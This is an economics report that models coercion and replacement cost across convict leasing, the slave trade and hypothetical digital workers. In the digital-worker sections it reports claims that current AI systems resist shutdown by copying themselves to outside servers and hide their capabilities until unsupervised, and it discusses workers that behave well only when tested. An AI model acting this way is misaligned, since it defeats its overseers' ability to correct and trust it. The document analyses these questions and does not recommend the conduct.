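Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, found that migrants already in the country earned more afterwards. They were more likely to change employers, but also more likely to stay with the same firm. Both could increase because fewer workers left the country. For example, if the number going home out of every 100 workers whose contracts ended fell from 40 to 20, the number changing firms could rise from 5 to 15 and the number staying from 55 to 65.

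Firms hired fewer new migrants and paid them less. This makes sense if employers had been counting on keeping workers cheaply after the first contract. An employer who expected to gain 100 from a worker's second contract, and now expects only 60, has less reason to recruit new workers.

Naidu and colleagues attribute their results to monopsony, an employer's power to hold down wages because workers have few other jobs to go to. Models of coercion and efficiency wages also predict higher pay for workers who can more easily get another job. The study tracked earnings and job changes, not threats or abuse, so it doesn't show whether employers punished workers less. Its findings about new recruits are still a warning that a reform can help existing workers at the expense of those yet to arrive.

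### The worker as an asset

An owner could sell a slave, so if the slave died or was permanently injured, the owner lost some or all of the sale price. The owner therefore had a financial reason to keep the slave alive and fit, even without sympathy. In the same case, someone who only hired a worker lost the remaining work and the cost of finding another.

Suppose an employer can save 20 a year on each worker by spending less on food and medical care, but this raises the worker's chance of dying within the year by 3 percentage points.

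| Cost of replacing the worker | Expected yearly loss from extra deaths | Employer's net gain from neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 19.7 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 19.25 |
| 500 | 15 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 30 | −10 |

Neglect pays as long as a replacement costs less than about 667.

Replacement cost can affect punishment in the same way. In the running example with an outside option of 0, whipping is worthwhile for the principal if each whipping costs less than 11.25. Suppose its only cost is that one whipping in 100 cripples the worker for life. The principal will prefer the whip if a replacement costs less than 1,125, and will rely on pay if it costs more. If each attempt is a week's work, 1,125 is about two and a half years' output.

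Harsh punishment is meant to make people work, whereas neglect saves money without giving them a reason to work harder. An expensive worker is safer from either only to the extent that it would cause lasting damage. An owner could still humiliate a valuable slave or threaten to sell her child without lowering her price.

Most of the historical evidence on replacement cost consists of death rates, which combine the effects of neglect, overwork, disease, accidents and violence. They are better evidence of neglect and overwork than of how often or how severely employers punished people.

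### Convicts for hire

After the American Civil War, most freed people had somewhat better alternatives than under slavery. Ransom and Sutch's 1977 study, cited in Brinkley's (1999) review of *One Dies, Get Another*, suggests that freed people worked fewer hours and days, and that fewer members of each family worked in the fields. But Southern states also began leasing prisoners, many of them black, to private employers. *One Dies, Get Another* (Mancini, 1996) covers this system from 1866 to 1928. The states wanted cheap labour and money for their bankrupt treasuries, and they were responding to a perceived rise in crime.

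Convicts were cheap to lease. According to Cliffipedia's *Convict leasing*, Georgia's first lease in 1868 gave a railway contractor 100 black prisoners for $2,500, or $25 each. A month later, the state supplied another 100 for $10 each. Who Built America?'s *Convict Leasing in the South* reports that employers made more profit by spending less on food, clothing and medical care, and could rent another convict if one died.

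Digital History's *Convict Lease System* (2019) reports that a quarter of all black leased convicts in Alabama died in 1873. Death rates among leased convicts were about ten times those of prisoners in states without leasing. Some camps may have been even deadlier. An 1893 essay by the journalist Ida B. Wells, reproduced in Abolition Notes' *The Convict Lease System*, quotes a newspaper report of a camp where 10% of the prisoners died each month. At that rate, 72% of a group would die within a year.

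These comparisons are with other prisoners, not with slaves, so they do not directly test whether ownership protected people. But the death rate among slaves in the United States must have been far below 25% a year, because the enslaved population grew from about 900,000 in 1800 to almost 4 million in 1860, mostly through births.

The difference fits the theory of replacement cost. Outside options are a less obvious explanation, because both slaves and convicts risked violence if they ran away. But many convicts worked in mines and on railways, which were more dangerous than most farms. Convicts' sentences would also end, so an employer had little reason to protect their health for later years. To isolate the effect of ownership, we would need death rates for slaves and convicts of the same age who did the same work.

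The states could have changed the employers' incentives by charging them for each death. In the earlier example, a charge of 667 per death would have made neglect unprofitable. But leasing brought in about 10% of Alabama's revenue in 1883 and nearly 73% in 1898, and the courts could supply more prisoners.

*Prison Labor* (Archibong and Obikili, 2020) provides quantitative evidence, from 65 years of Nigerian prison records, that governments imprison more people when prison labour is valuable. Under British rule, when the government used prisoners mainly as labour, good economic conditions increased incarceration. Replacement cost is therefore partly a political choice, because authorities who respond to a boom by arresting more people can keep convict workers cheap even as free workers become expensive. The study did not measure how prisoners were treated.

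There is also some evidence of punishment for poor work. Wells describes a pregnant young woman on a Mississippi convict farm whose captors tied her up by the thumbs for failing to finish a day's work. Her baby was born prematurely and died. Testimony like this proves that some employers used pain as an incentive, but not that they used it more often than slaveowners had. The evidence linking cheap replacement to punishment is therefore weaker than the evidence linking it to neglect.

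### The end of the British slave trade

Caribbean planters had long been able to replace dead slaves with new captives from Africa. According to Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy*, one in three new arrivals died within three years. Before the 1760s, owners generally found it cheaper to work slaves to death and import replacements than to look after those they had. John Newton, a slave-ship captain who later campaigned against the trade, heard a planter in Antigua explain this calculation in 1751.

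If replacement cost determined how planters treated enslaved people, conditions should have improved after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. Thierens (2009), in *History This Week*, writes that people expected owners to be "moved by necessity" to treat slaves better. Some planters insisted that they had, but abolitionists disagreed. Both sides had an interest in the answer, because proof of improvement would have weakened the case for Parliament to intervene.

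Most later accounts support the abolitionists' view. According to the encyclopedia article *Amelioration*, the ban did not bring the improvements that the antislavery movement had expected. The British government began a reform programme in 1823, and its relative failure helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery. Gosse, in *Abolition and Plantation Management in Jamaica, 1807-1838*, finds that many sugar planters refused to adopt a more conciliatory style of management, such as task work, in which people may stop once they have finished a set amount. Output and productivity fell, and the ban was disastrous for the health of the enslaved population.

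Labor scarcity may explain why a higher replacement cost did not lead to better treatment. Suppose an estate has 200 workers, and deaths exceed births by 3% a year. Without new captives, it will have about 147 workers after ten years, and each must do over a third more work to harvest the same crop. The ban therefore gave planters a reason to keep people alive, but it also gave them a reason to drive those people harder, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

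The people making daily decisions may also have had different incentives from the owners. Many Jamaican estates belonged to people who lived in Britain, and a hired manager judged by the year's sugar crop would not bear the cost of a slave's death himself. Or the planters may have made a mistake, as Gosse's account of their refusal to change suggests. In the models, principals recognize what is profitable and do it.

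Even reliable death rates from before and after the 1807 ban would be hard to interpret. If a third of new arrivals died within three years, their death rate was about 13% a year. If they made up a fifth of the workforce and everyone else died at 4% a year, the overall rate would be 5.7%. Once imports stopped and the last arrivals had been there for three years, the overall rate would fall to 4% without any improvement in treatment. An ageing population could instead raise the rate. Treatment may also have started to change well before the ban, since Discovering Bristol describes the period before the 1760s as particularly brutal.

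Measuring the harm from field labour poses a similar problem. Planters moved people to lighter work when their health failed, so a simple comparison would make the fields look safer than they were. In newer statistical work, Simon Smith corrected for this by estimating how long field workers would have lived if they had never worked in the fields. Brasenose College's *Research Sketch* reports that continuous fieldwork on a sugar estate shortened survival times by about 30%. Women had less protection because they were less likely to become supervisors.

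Smith's estimate measures the damage from a type of work, not from punishment, and it does not show whether planters became more careful after 1807. One obstacle to finding out is that the records started late. In 1815, eight years after the ban, abolitionists were still demanding compulsory registration of slaves to monitor what was happening to the enslaved population.

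## What the models predict for workers who are cheap to delete or replace

A digital worker is a program that does work a person might otherwise do. Much of the writing on them concerns whole brain emulations, or "ems", hypothetical programs that copy a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. More recent writing concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that has human-level abilities but need not copy anyone. An owner could duplicate, pause or delete either kind of worker, or restore it from a saved state.

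Chwe, Acemoglu and Wolitzky, and Shapiro and Stiglitz modeled human workers. The calculations below are this report's own extensions of their models to digital workers. Published predictions about digital workers appear under their authors' names. The calculations assume that a digital worker dislikes effort, can hide how hard it works, cares whether it continues to exist and can suffer.

### No property and no exit

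The law already puts AI systems in the position of the penniless worker. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, point out in *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, published by the Windfall Trust, that AI systems belong to whoever creates them, so an AGI would own neither its labour nor its earnings. If it refused to work, its owner could delete it and train a more compliant version.

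The owner of such a worker can't collect fines or bonds, so the gap of 2.5 between success and failure has to come from rewards or pain. Money is a poor reward for a worker that can't keep or spend it, so the owner would have to offer something the worker can use, such as free time, a faster processor or pleasant virtual surroundings.

If rewards of this kind are cheap, an owner has much less to gain from cruelty. Suppose that making the worker one unit better or worse off costs the owner only 0.01, and that the worker cannot leave. Rewards alone then cost 0.0225 per attempt, and pain alone costs 0.0025. Choosing pain therefore saves the owner only 0.02 but leaves the worker 2.5 units worse off. An owner who gave the worker's payoff even 1% of the weight he gave his own would choose rewards. If each unit of reward or pain cost 1 instead, that weight would have to exceed 80%. Not every reward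 would be cheap, however, since free time uses as much computing power as work does.

If the worker cannot leave, the participation constraint no longer applies. In Chwe's model, the owner then pays nothing and relies on the threat of pain, and the worker's average payoff is −1.25.

The same change makes guns cheap in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. For a digital worker, "guns" would mean whatever stops it from copying itself elsewhere, such as an isolated network. The table continues their worked example, in which a success is worth 2, the outside option is 0 and first-best effort is 0.67. Pay is zero in every row.

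| Cost of guns (*η*) | Effort | Pain after failure | Loss from effort | Average loss from pain | Worker's payoff | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −1.20 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 8.1 | 1.32 | 0.89 | −2.21 | 1.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 50 | 2.95 | 0.98 | −3.93 | 1.88 |

As guns become cheaper, the threatened pain rises more than twentyfold, but the average loss from pain rises only from 0.70 to 0.98 because the worker rarely fails. Most of the additional harm comes from overwork. In the last row, the effort harms the worker by 2.95 and produces output worth only 1.96. The owner still gains because he does not bear that harm. These figures assume that pain has no upper limit and costs nothing to inflict.

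Holding a digital worker might not be cheap. Salib and Goldstein write that current AI systems sometimes resist shutdown, including by trying to copy themselves to external servers, and that AGIs would be harder and more expensive to punish and watch than people. But one secure data centre could hold thousands of workers, which would spread the cost.

### How cheap copies affect threats

A planter who severely whipped a slave could lose a week's work or a valuable slave. An owner with a saved copy of a digital worker can avoid both losses, because he can run another copy during the punishment and restore the worker if the punishment damages it. Like the employers who leased convicts, he would also have little financial reason to take care of any one worker.

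Punishment would still use computing power, because a worker has to be running to suffer. Suppose a punishment of 2.5 takes an hour of running time that costs the owner 0.05. Then λ, the cost of inflicting a unit of pain, is 0.02. It was 7.2, or 360 times as high, for the planter who lost a week's output.

But cheap copies can also make threats harder to believe. In Xu Lee's model, the principal carries out a costly punishment because an agent who sees an empty threat will never work hard again. An owner with a saved copy can avoid that loss by skipping the punishment, deleting the worker that noticed and loading a copy that has no memory of it. A worker should therefore believe a threat only if carrying it out would cost the owner no more than replacing the worker.

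For example, if a replacement costs 0.1 and λ is 1, the worker should not believe any threat of more than 0.1, far below the 2.5 needed. A threat of 2.5 is credible only if λ is 0.04 or less, because the owner will punish the worker only if that costs no more than replacing it. Promises are also hard to believe, since an owner who breaks one can restore a copy of the worker from before he made it.

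An owner might get around this with a program that punishes failure automatically and that he cannot stop. He could also let his other workers see what happens. If thousands of copies were watching, he would have a reason to punish one of them to deter the rest, just as a large employer may dismiss a shirker even when doing so loses money.

A commenter on *The Future of Slavery*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, suggests a cheaper method. The owner could raise one em under harsh punishment, copy it many times and only pretend that he would punish the copies. If the training cost 1,000 and the owner made a million copies, the training cost per copy would be 0.001. The copies would remember real punishments that only the original had undergone. The trick would work only while the copies didn't know about it, and an em that knew its owner could fake everything it saw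 would have reason to doubt the threat.

### When replacing a poor worker beats punishing one

If a digital worker shirks because it gains by shirking, an identical copy will shirk too, since it has the same preferences and faces the same incentives. Replacing the worker helps only if the new one is different, or if the owner restores the old one to an earlier state in which it was fresher or more willing to work.

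Suppose one candidate in 1,000 would work hard with no incentive. The owner gives each candidate 100 attempts at a task. A hard worker succeeds about 90 times and a shirker about 50. A shirker would reach 75 successes only about once in 3.5 million tests. If each test costs 10, finding a willing worker costs about 10,000. The owner can then copy that worker as often as he likes.

Pain, by contrast, costs the owner something on every job. A captive worker who fails one time in ten and suffers 2.5 for each failure costs the owner 0.25λ per attempt. At λ = 1, the search recovers its cost after 40,000 attempts. At λ = 0.02 it takes two million, but a million copies would reach that total after two attempts each. Unless pain costs the owner nothing, selection eventually becomes cheaper if he has enough work to do.

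The economist Bryan Caplan makes the same point without calculations in a 2016 Econlib post, writing that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on torturing and frightening them. A reader of Hanson's blog asks why, when hiring and firing cost almost nothing, anyone would bother to find out how productive torture is.

When an owner can't observe effort, selection works less well, and so does punishment. A worker that guesses it is being tested can work hard during the test and shirk afterwards. Salib and Goldstein write that current AI systems sometimes hide their capabilities until they can use them without close supervision. An owner could make tests harder to recognize, or keep a weak incentive in place for any workers that fooled him.

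Hanson also doubts that docile workers would be the most productive. He found no data on docility among slaves, but personality researchers class docility with passivity, which correlates with neuroticism and, less strongly, with agreeableness. In most jobs today, neurotic people are less productive. This evidence describes the personalities people have now, and an owner choosing from a large enough population could look for someone both docile and capable, although the search would still take longer for a job that required initiative.

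### Deletion in place of dismissal

Shapiro and Stiglitz's no-shirking condition assumes that a dismissed worker looks for another job. It has to change if workers are instead deleted when their jobs end for any reason. Let *D* be the value of deletion to the worker, on a scale where 0 is the value of existing with no pay, no pain and no effort. The wage *w* is now the yearly value to the worker of everything it receives, including its living conditions. As before, *e* is the yearly disutility of effort, *q* the rate at which the owner catches shirkers, *b* the rate at which jobs end for other reasons and *r* the discount rate.

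A shirker saves *e* a year but runs a yearly risk *q* of losing *V_N* − *D*, the difference between a working life and deletion. Hard work is worthwhile if:

*q*(*V_N* − *D*) ≥ *e*

The value of a working life satisfies *rV_N* = *w* − *e* − *b*(*V_N* − *D*). Subtracting *rD* from both sides and collecting terms gives:

(*r* + *b*)(*V_N* − *D*) = *w* − *e* − *rD*

Combining the two results gives the deletion condition:

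*w* ≥ *e* + *rD* + (*r* + *b*)*e*/*q*

With the earlier numbers and *D* = 0, this is 1 + 0 + 0.15 = 1.15, compared with 2.05 for dismissal at 10% unemployment. The deletion condition does not include unemployment because a deleted worker never finds another job.

| Value of deletion to the worker (*D*) | Least the owner must provide each year (*w*) | Value of the working life (*V_N*) |
|---|---|---|
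| −23 | 0 | −22 |
| −10 | 0.65 | −9 |
| 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 11 |

In every row the worker prefers working to deletion by exactly 1, which is just enough to stop it from shirking. In the first row it works without pay and has a life worth −22, because it regards deletion as slightly worse. An owner could therefore run a cruel workplace without punishing workers with pain, if they feared deletion enough.

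The threat of deletion motivates a worker only if it prefers continuing to being deleted. Suppose *D* is 0 and the worker's surroundings are so unpleasant that *w* is −0.5. The worker loses 0.5 a year even when it does no work, so it benefits from being caught and deleted. At *w* = 0.8, the worker would enjoy an idle life but would still prefer deletion to a life of hard work.

The owner can respond by raising *w* to 1.15. Or he can use pain and stop the worker from escaping it through deletion, by refusing to delete the worker or by restoring it whenever it deletes itself. A shirker saves 1 a year and the owner catches it once a year on average, so pain equivalent to losing 1 each time is enough to deter shirking, whatever else the worker receives. At *w* = −0.5, a diligent worker then loses 1.5 a year forever, a lifetime value of −30. The power to delete workers removes the need for pain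 only while they prefer their lives to nonexistence, or fear deletion more than they dislike their lives.

A free em could be in much the same position as one with an owner, because dismissal would amount to deletion if it couldn't pay for its hardware. Hanson answers that an em short of money could remain free by running more slowly, which would cost less. That option raises the value of losing a job above *D* and weakens the threat of dismissal.

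### Copies that expect deletion anyway

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects most emulations, or ems, to be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Carl Shulman explains why this might pay in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). People's productivity varies greatly with fatigue, distraction and boredom, so an owner could save an em at its most productive moment, make a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

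This practice greatly increases *b* in the deletion condition. A copy that lasts one day on average has a *b* of 365 a year. If the owner still catches shirkers only once a year, *w* has to be about 366 for the threat of deletion to be sufficient, because the copy has almost nothing to lose. To bring *w* down to 1.04, the owner would have to catch shirkers within about an hour. So an owner who routinely deletes workers after a day's work can also use deletion to motivate them only if he watches them very closely.

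Shulman proposes using workers who don't mind being deleted or replaced. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for aims they share. Some people might already be willing to accept deletion. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. An emulation who believes it would survive might regard being deleted and replaced with a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country.

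If owners selected workers who see a fresh copy as themselves, deletion would no longer work as a threat, because a deleted worker would lose only a few memories. Giving the worker a better life would not increase the loss, since the copy would have that life too. A superorganism does not need the threat because its members share its aims.

Shulman argues that competition would favour these superorganisms. If owners can copy ems freely, ems' wages should fall towards the cost of the computers that run them, and even a modest advantage in productivity would let a superorganism outbid self-interested ems for hardware. A superorganism could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best copies and delete the others. To keep its members loyal, it could test a saved state exhaustively, then replace each copy with a fresh one from that state before experience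 changed the copy's values.

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson objects that species and human organizations achieve much less shared loyalty at large scales than at small ones. The warning is reasonable, but people and animals cannot produce a million members with identical values. The objection is strongest for jobs in which copies must learn for months, since Shulman's remedy of frequent replacement would lose what they had learned.

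The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed similar possibilities in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary, Bostrom thought that artificial minds might be much like slaves and that owners might select them for liking it. He was unsure whether emulations would be happy to work all the time. Their lives could lack today's causes of misery such as injury, but evolution might not have made happiness the best aid to hard work. In the long run, the most efficient workers might not be conscious at all.

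Hanson replied in the discussion that a low wage is not like slavery. A poor em would work long hours but need not suffer hunger, cold, sickness or pain. Another participant answered that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurance about what would happen to the copy, because they wouldn't regard the copy as themselves. The copy would then have to work under a contract that the original accepted, much as parents may have accepted factory jobs for their children. Its working conditions could be far worse than any it would have agreed to itself.

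### Would owners of emulations use pain?

In his book, Hanson inferred from the rarity of physical punishment in modern industry that pain would seldom be useful for motivating ems. Caplan replied in a 2016 review for Econlib that an employer who tried to use pain on free workers would lose them. As an example of fear motivating very complex work, he pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time.

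Chwe's model supports Caplan on this point. In the model, employers don't use pain on workers who have good alternatives, even when it would be an effective incentive, so we can infer little from its rarity among free workers about how well it would work on captives. The bomb project is weaker evidence, because the scientists may also have worked hard for other reasons.

Caplan (2016) adds that employers could measure an em's ability very well by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death incentives and seeing what they achieved. They could then tell every other copy, "Perform at your potential or we'll inflict horrible pain on you." He thinks imperfect information about ability is the only self-interested reason not to treat workers as slaves, because employers who set harsh quotas without knowing workers' abilities punish many people for failing to do the impossible. For example,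 an owner who executed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would kill nine workers in ten.

In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that a boss who can see every rower in a galley can whip the idle ones. If he sees only the ship's speed, he has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he sees only when it arrives, the weather will hide most of what the rowers did. Knowing how hard each man could row does not solve either problem.

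Hanson also argues that in complex jobs most of a worker's advantage comes from knowing local circumstances, not from concealing a permanent ability. Sappington's model, in which only the agent knows whether conditions are good or bad, closely fits this case. By testing copies in advance, the owner would learn how much an em can produce under each set of conditions, but not which conditions it is facing. Resentful workers can also look for hidden ways to do damage, and Hanson adds that the threat of pain can make it harder to think clearly.

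But copying could provide more information than either of them allows. If 100 identical copies do similar tasks under the same conditions, a hard-working group will almost always have at least 75 successes, and a group of shirkers almost never will. The owner could threaten each member with pain of a little over 1 if the group falls short. If identical copies all make the same choice, this threat makes hard work worthwhile, and the owner almost never has to carry it out.

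But a copy that treats its choice as independent of the others' choices will see that one idle worker in 100 barely affects the total, so it will shirk, and the others may too. Whether the threat works depends on how copies reason about one another, and tests of their individual ability would not show that.

Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, notes that if ems run much faster than people, a human owner who checks their work once a day would check it once every three or four years of their time. At four years, *q* is at most 0.25. The deletion condition then requires *w* to be at least 1.6 instead of 1.15, and an owner who relied on pain would have to threaten pain of 4 each time instead of 1. The owner could appoint em managers, who would be fast enough to watch the workers, but he would then have to motivate the managers.

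In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson draws on the economics of slavery to argue that owners usually beat slaves less and rewarded them more when the work was complex. He expects full control backed by pain to be efficient in a few em jobs, and debt or a share of earnings to work better in most. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Hansen (2016) warns that some of the historical statements in Hanson's post are wrong and others contestable, but Fenoaltea and Dari-Mattiacci also found versions of the link between complex work and milder treatment.

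A reader of the post applies Domar's reasoning to argue that low wages could also make slavery barely profitable. If competition leaves free ems earning only 0.1% more than it costs to run them, an owner saves at most that 0.1% on wages by enslaving one, and monitoring that costs as much would cancel the saving. The owner might also gain by making the em work harder, which this limit does not cover.

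### The economic case for rights

Salib and Goldstein argue that AGIs should have rights because unfree labour is bad for growth. A worker who cannot keep what they produce has no reason to work hard or invent anything. Owners may keep talented workers away from the most valuable jobs, and workers without wages cannot compare pay to find those jobs. Unfree workers also cannot make binding contracts or answer for the harm they do.

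Salib and Goldstein support this with historical evidence. Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that the abolition of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%. On Soviet collective farms, the roughly 3% of sown land that stayed in private hands produced 40% to 60% of the country's food. The Soviet comparison probably overstates the benefit of private farming, because families could neglect the collective fields to save their best efforts for their own plots.

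Salib and Goldstein's claim about effort seems to conflict with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that coercion makes people work harder. The disagreement is about what coercion costs. A captive who is neither paid nor threatened will shirk, as Salib and Goldstein expect, but one under a cheap and credible threat will not. Salib and Goldstein mainly answer that threats against AGIs would be expensive and that the companies making them would have poor incentives. Their argument about innovation is stronger, because an owner who doesn't know what a worker might have discovered can't punish the worker for failing to discover it.

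The argument that ownership misallocates labor is strongest for work that would help the owner's rivals. Owners can rent workers out, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model a market in captives moves them to the most productive employers. But Salib and Goldstein note that OpenAI would be unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic.

Salib and Goldstein propose rights to own property, make contracts and bring legal claims for harm. In the running example, these rights would allow the worker to post a bond, make the owner's promises enforceable and rule out pain. Suppose the worker has saved 1.25 and has an outside option of 0. The owner then pays 1 on average for hard work, whereas he would pay nothing to a captive he could threaten credibly and at no cost. The worker gains 1.25 from the change and the owner loses 1, so the combined gain is only 0.25. A selfish owner would oppose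 the change, which fits their observation that unfree labour is often very profitable for those who control it.

The larger gain has to come from growth. Salib and Goldstein imagine that AIs with rights consume half of all resources, and argue that humans are still better off once the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. That would take about 36 years if rights raised annual growth from 3% to 5%, but about 143 years if they raised it only to 3.5%. Salib and Goldstein also suggest taxing AI wealth and giving AI companies a share of their AIs' earnings, so that the companies still have a reason to build them.

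In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the same economic rights would make violent conflict between humans and AIs less likely, because each side would gain from continuing to trade. They think a right not to suffer needless harm would, on its own, have little effect on that risk. But a ban on pain could matter a good deal to the workers themselves. In the running example with an outside option of 0, it restores a rent of 1.25 whenever the owner still wants hard work. Whether a right against needless harm would ban pain used as an incentive depends largely on how "needless" is defined, since an owner who uses pain this way would say he needs it.

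### Workers who do not fit the models

If a digital worker doesn't mind hard work, or if its owner can edit its motives, the owner doesn't need to make success any better for it than failure and only has to give instructions. Salib and Goldstein expect AGIs to have goals that differ from their owners'. Such a worker would have a reason to avoid effort even if it never tired, because working for its owner would not serve its own goals.

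Effort may also be easier to observe in a program than in a person. An owner who could reliably read a worker's reasoning could monitor its effort almost perfectly. A captive worker would then be spared the pain but would still be overworked.

Current language models are the closest thing to a test of these predictions, and people have been threatening them for years. The programmer who writes as minimaxir (2024) discovered the method by accident in March 2023, when he added the threat "or you will DIE" to a chatbot's instructions to make it follow a long list of rules. He later published an example in which promising the model a tip seemed to improve its behaviour, but a critic objected that nobody could measure whether tips worked.

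Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that AI models tend to do better under threat. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompting Science Report 3* by giving several models difficult multiple-choice questions with and without threats and offers of money. Neither threats nor offers generally had a significant effect on overall scores. Both improved results on some questions and worsened them on others, and it was hard to predict which.

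These results are evidence against threats as a reliable way to get better answers, at least from the models of that time. They are weaker evidence about whether a model has anything to lose, because a threat won't teach even a person the answer to a physics question. The threats also had little credibility, since the person making them had no evident means of carrying them out. A better test would use long tasks on which a model could visibly do more or less work, and would carry out the stated consequences.

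Even a clear effect would not show that a model can suffer. A language model learns from human writing, in which people under threat usually take more care, and it could imitate that pattern without feeling anything. Caplan believes that ems would not be conscious and would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, yet he expects threats of pain to work on them. If he were right, the incentive constraint would be the same, because it depends only on what the worker does to avoid the penalty. But the worker's losses in the tables, such as the −3.93 under cheap coercion, would describe behaviour and not harm to anyone.
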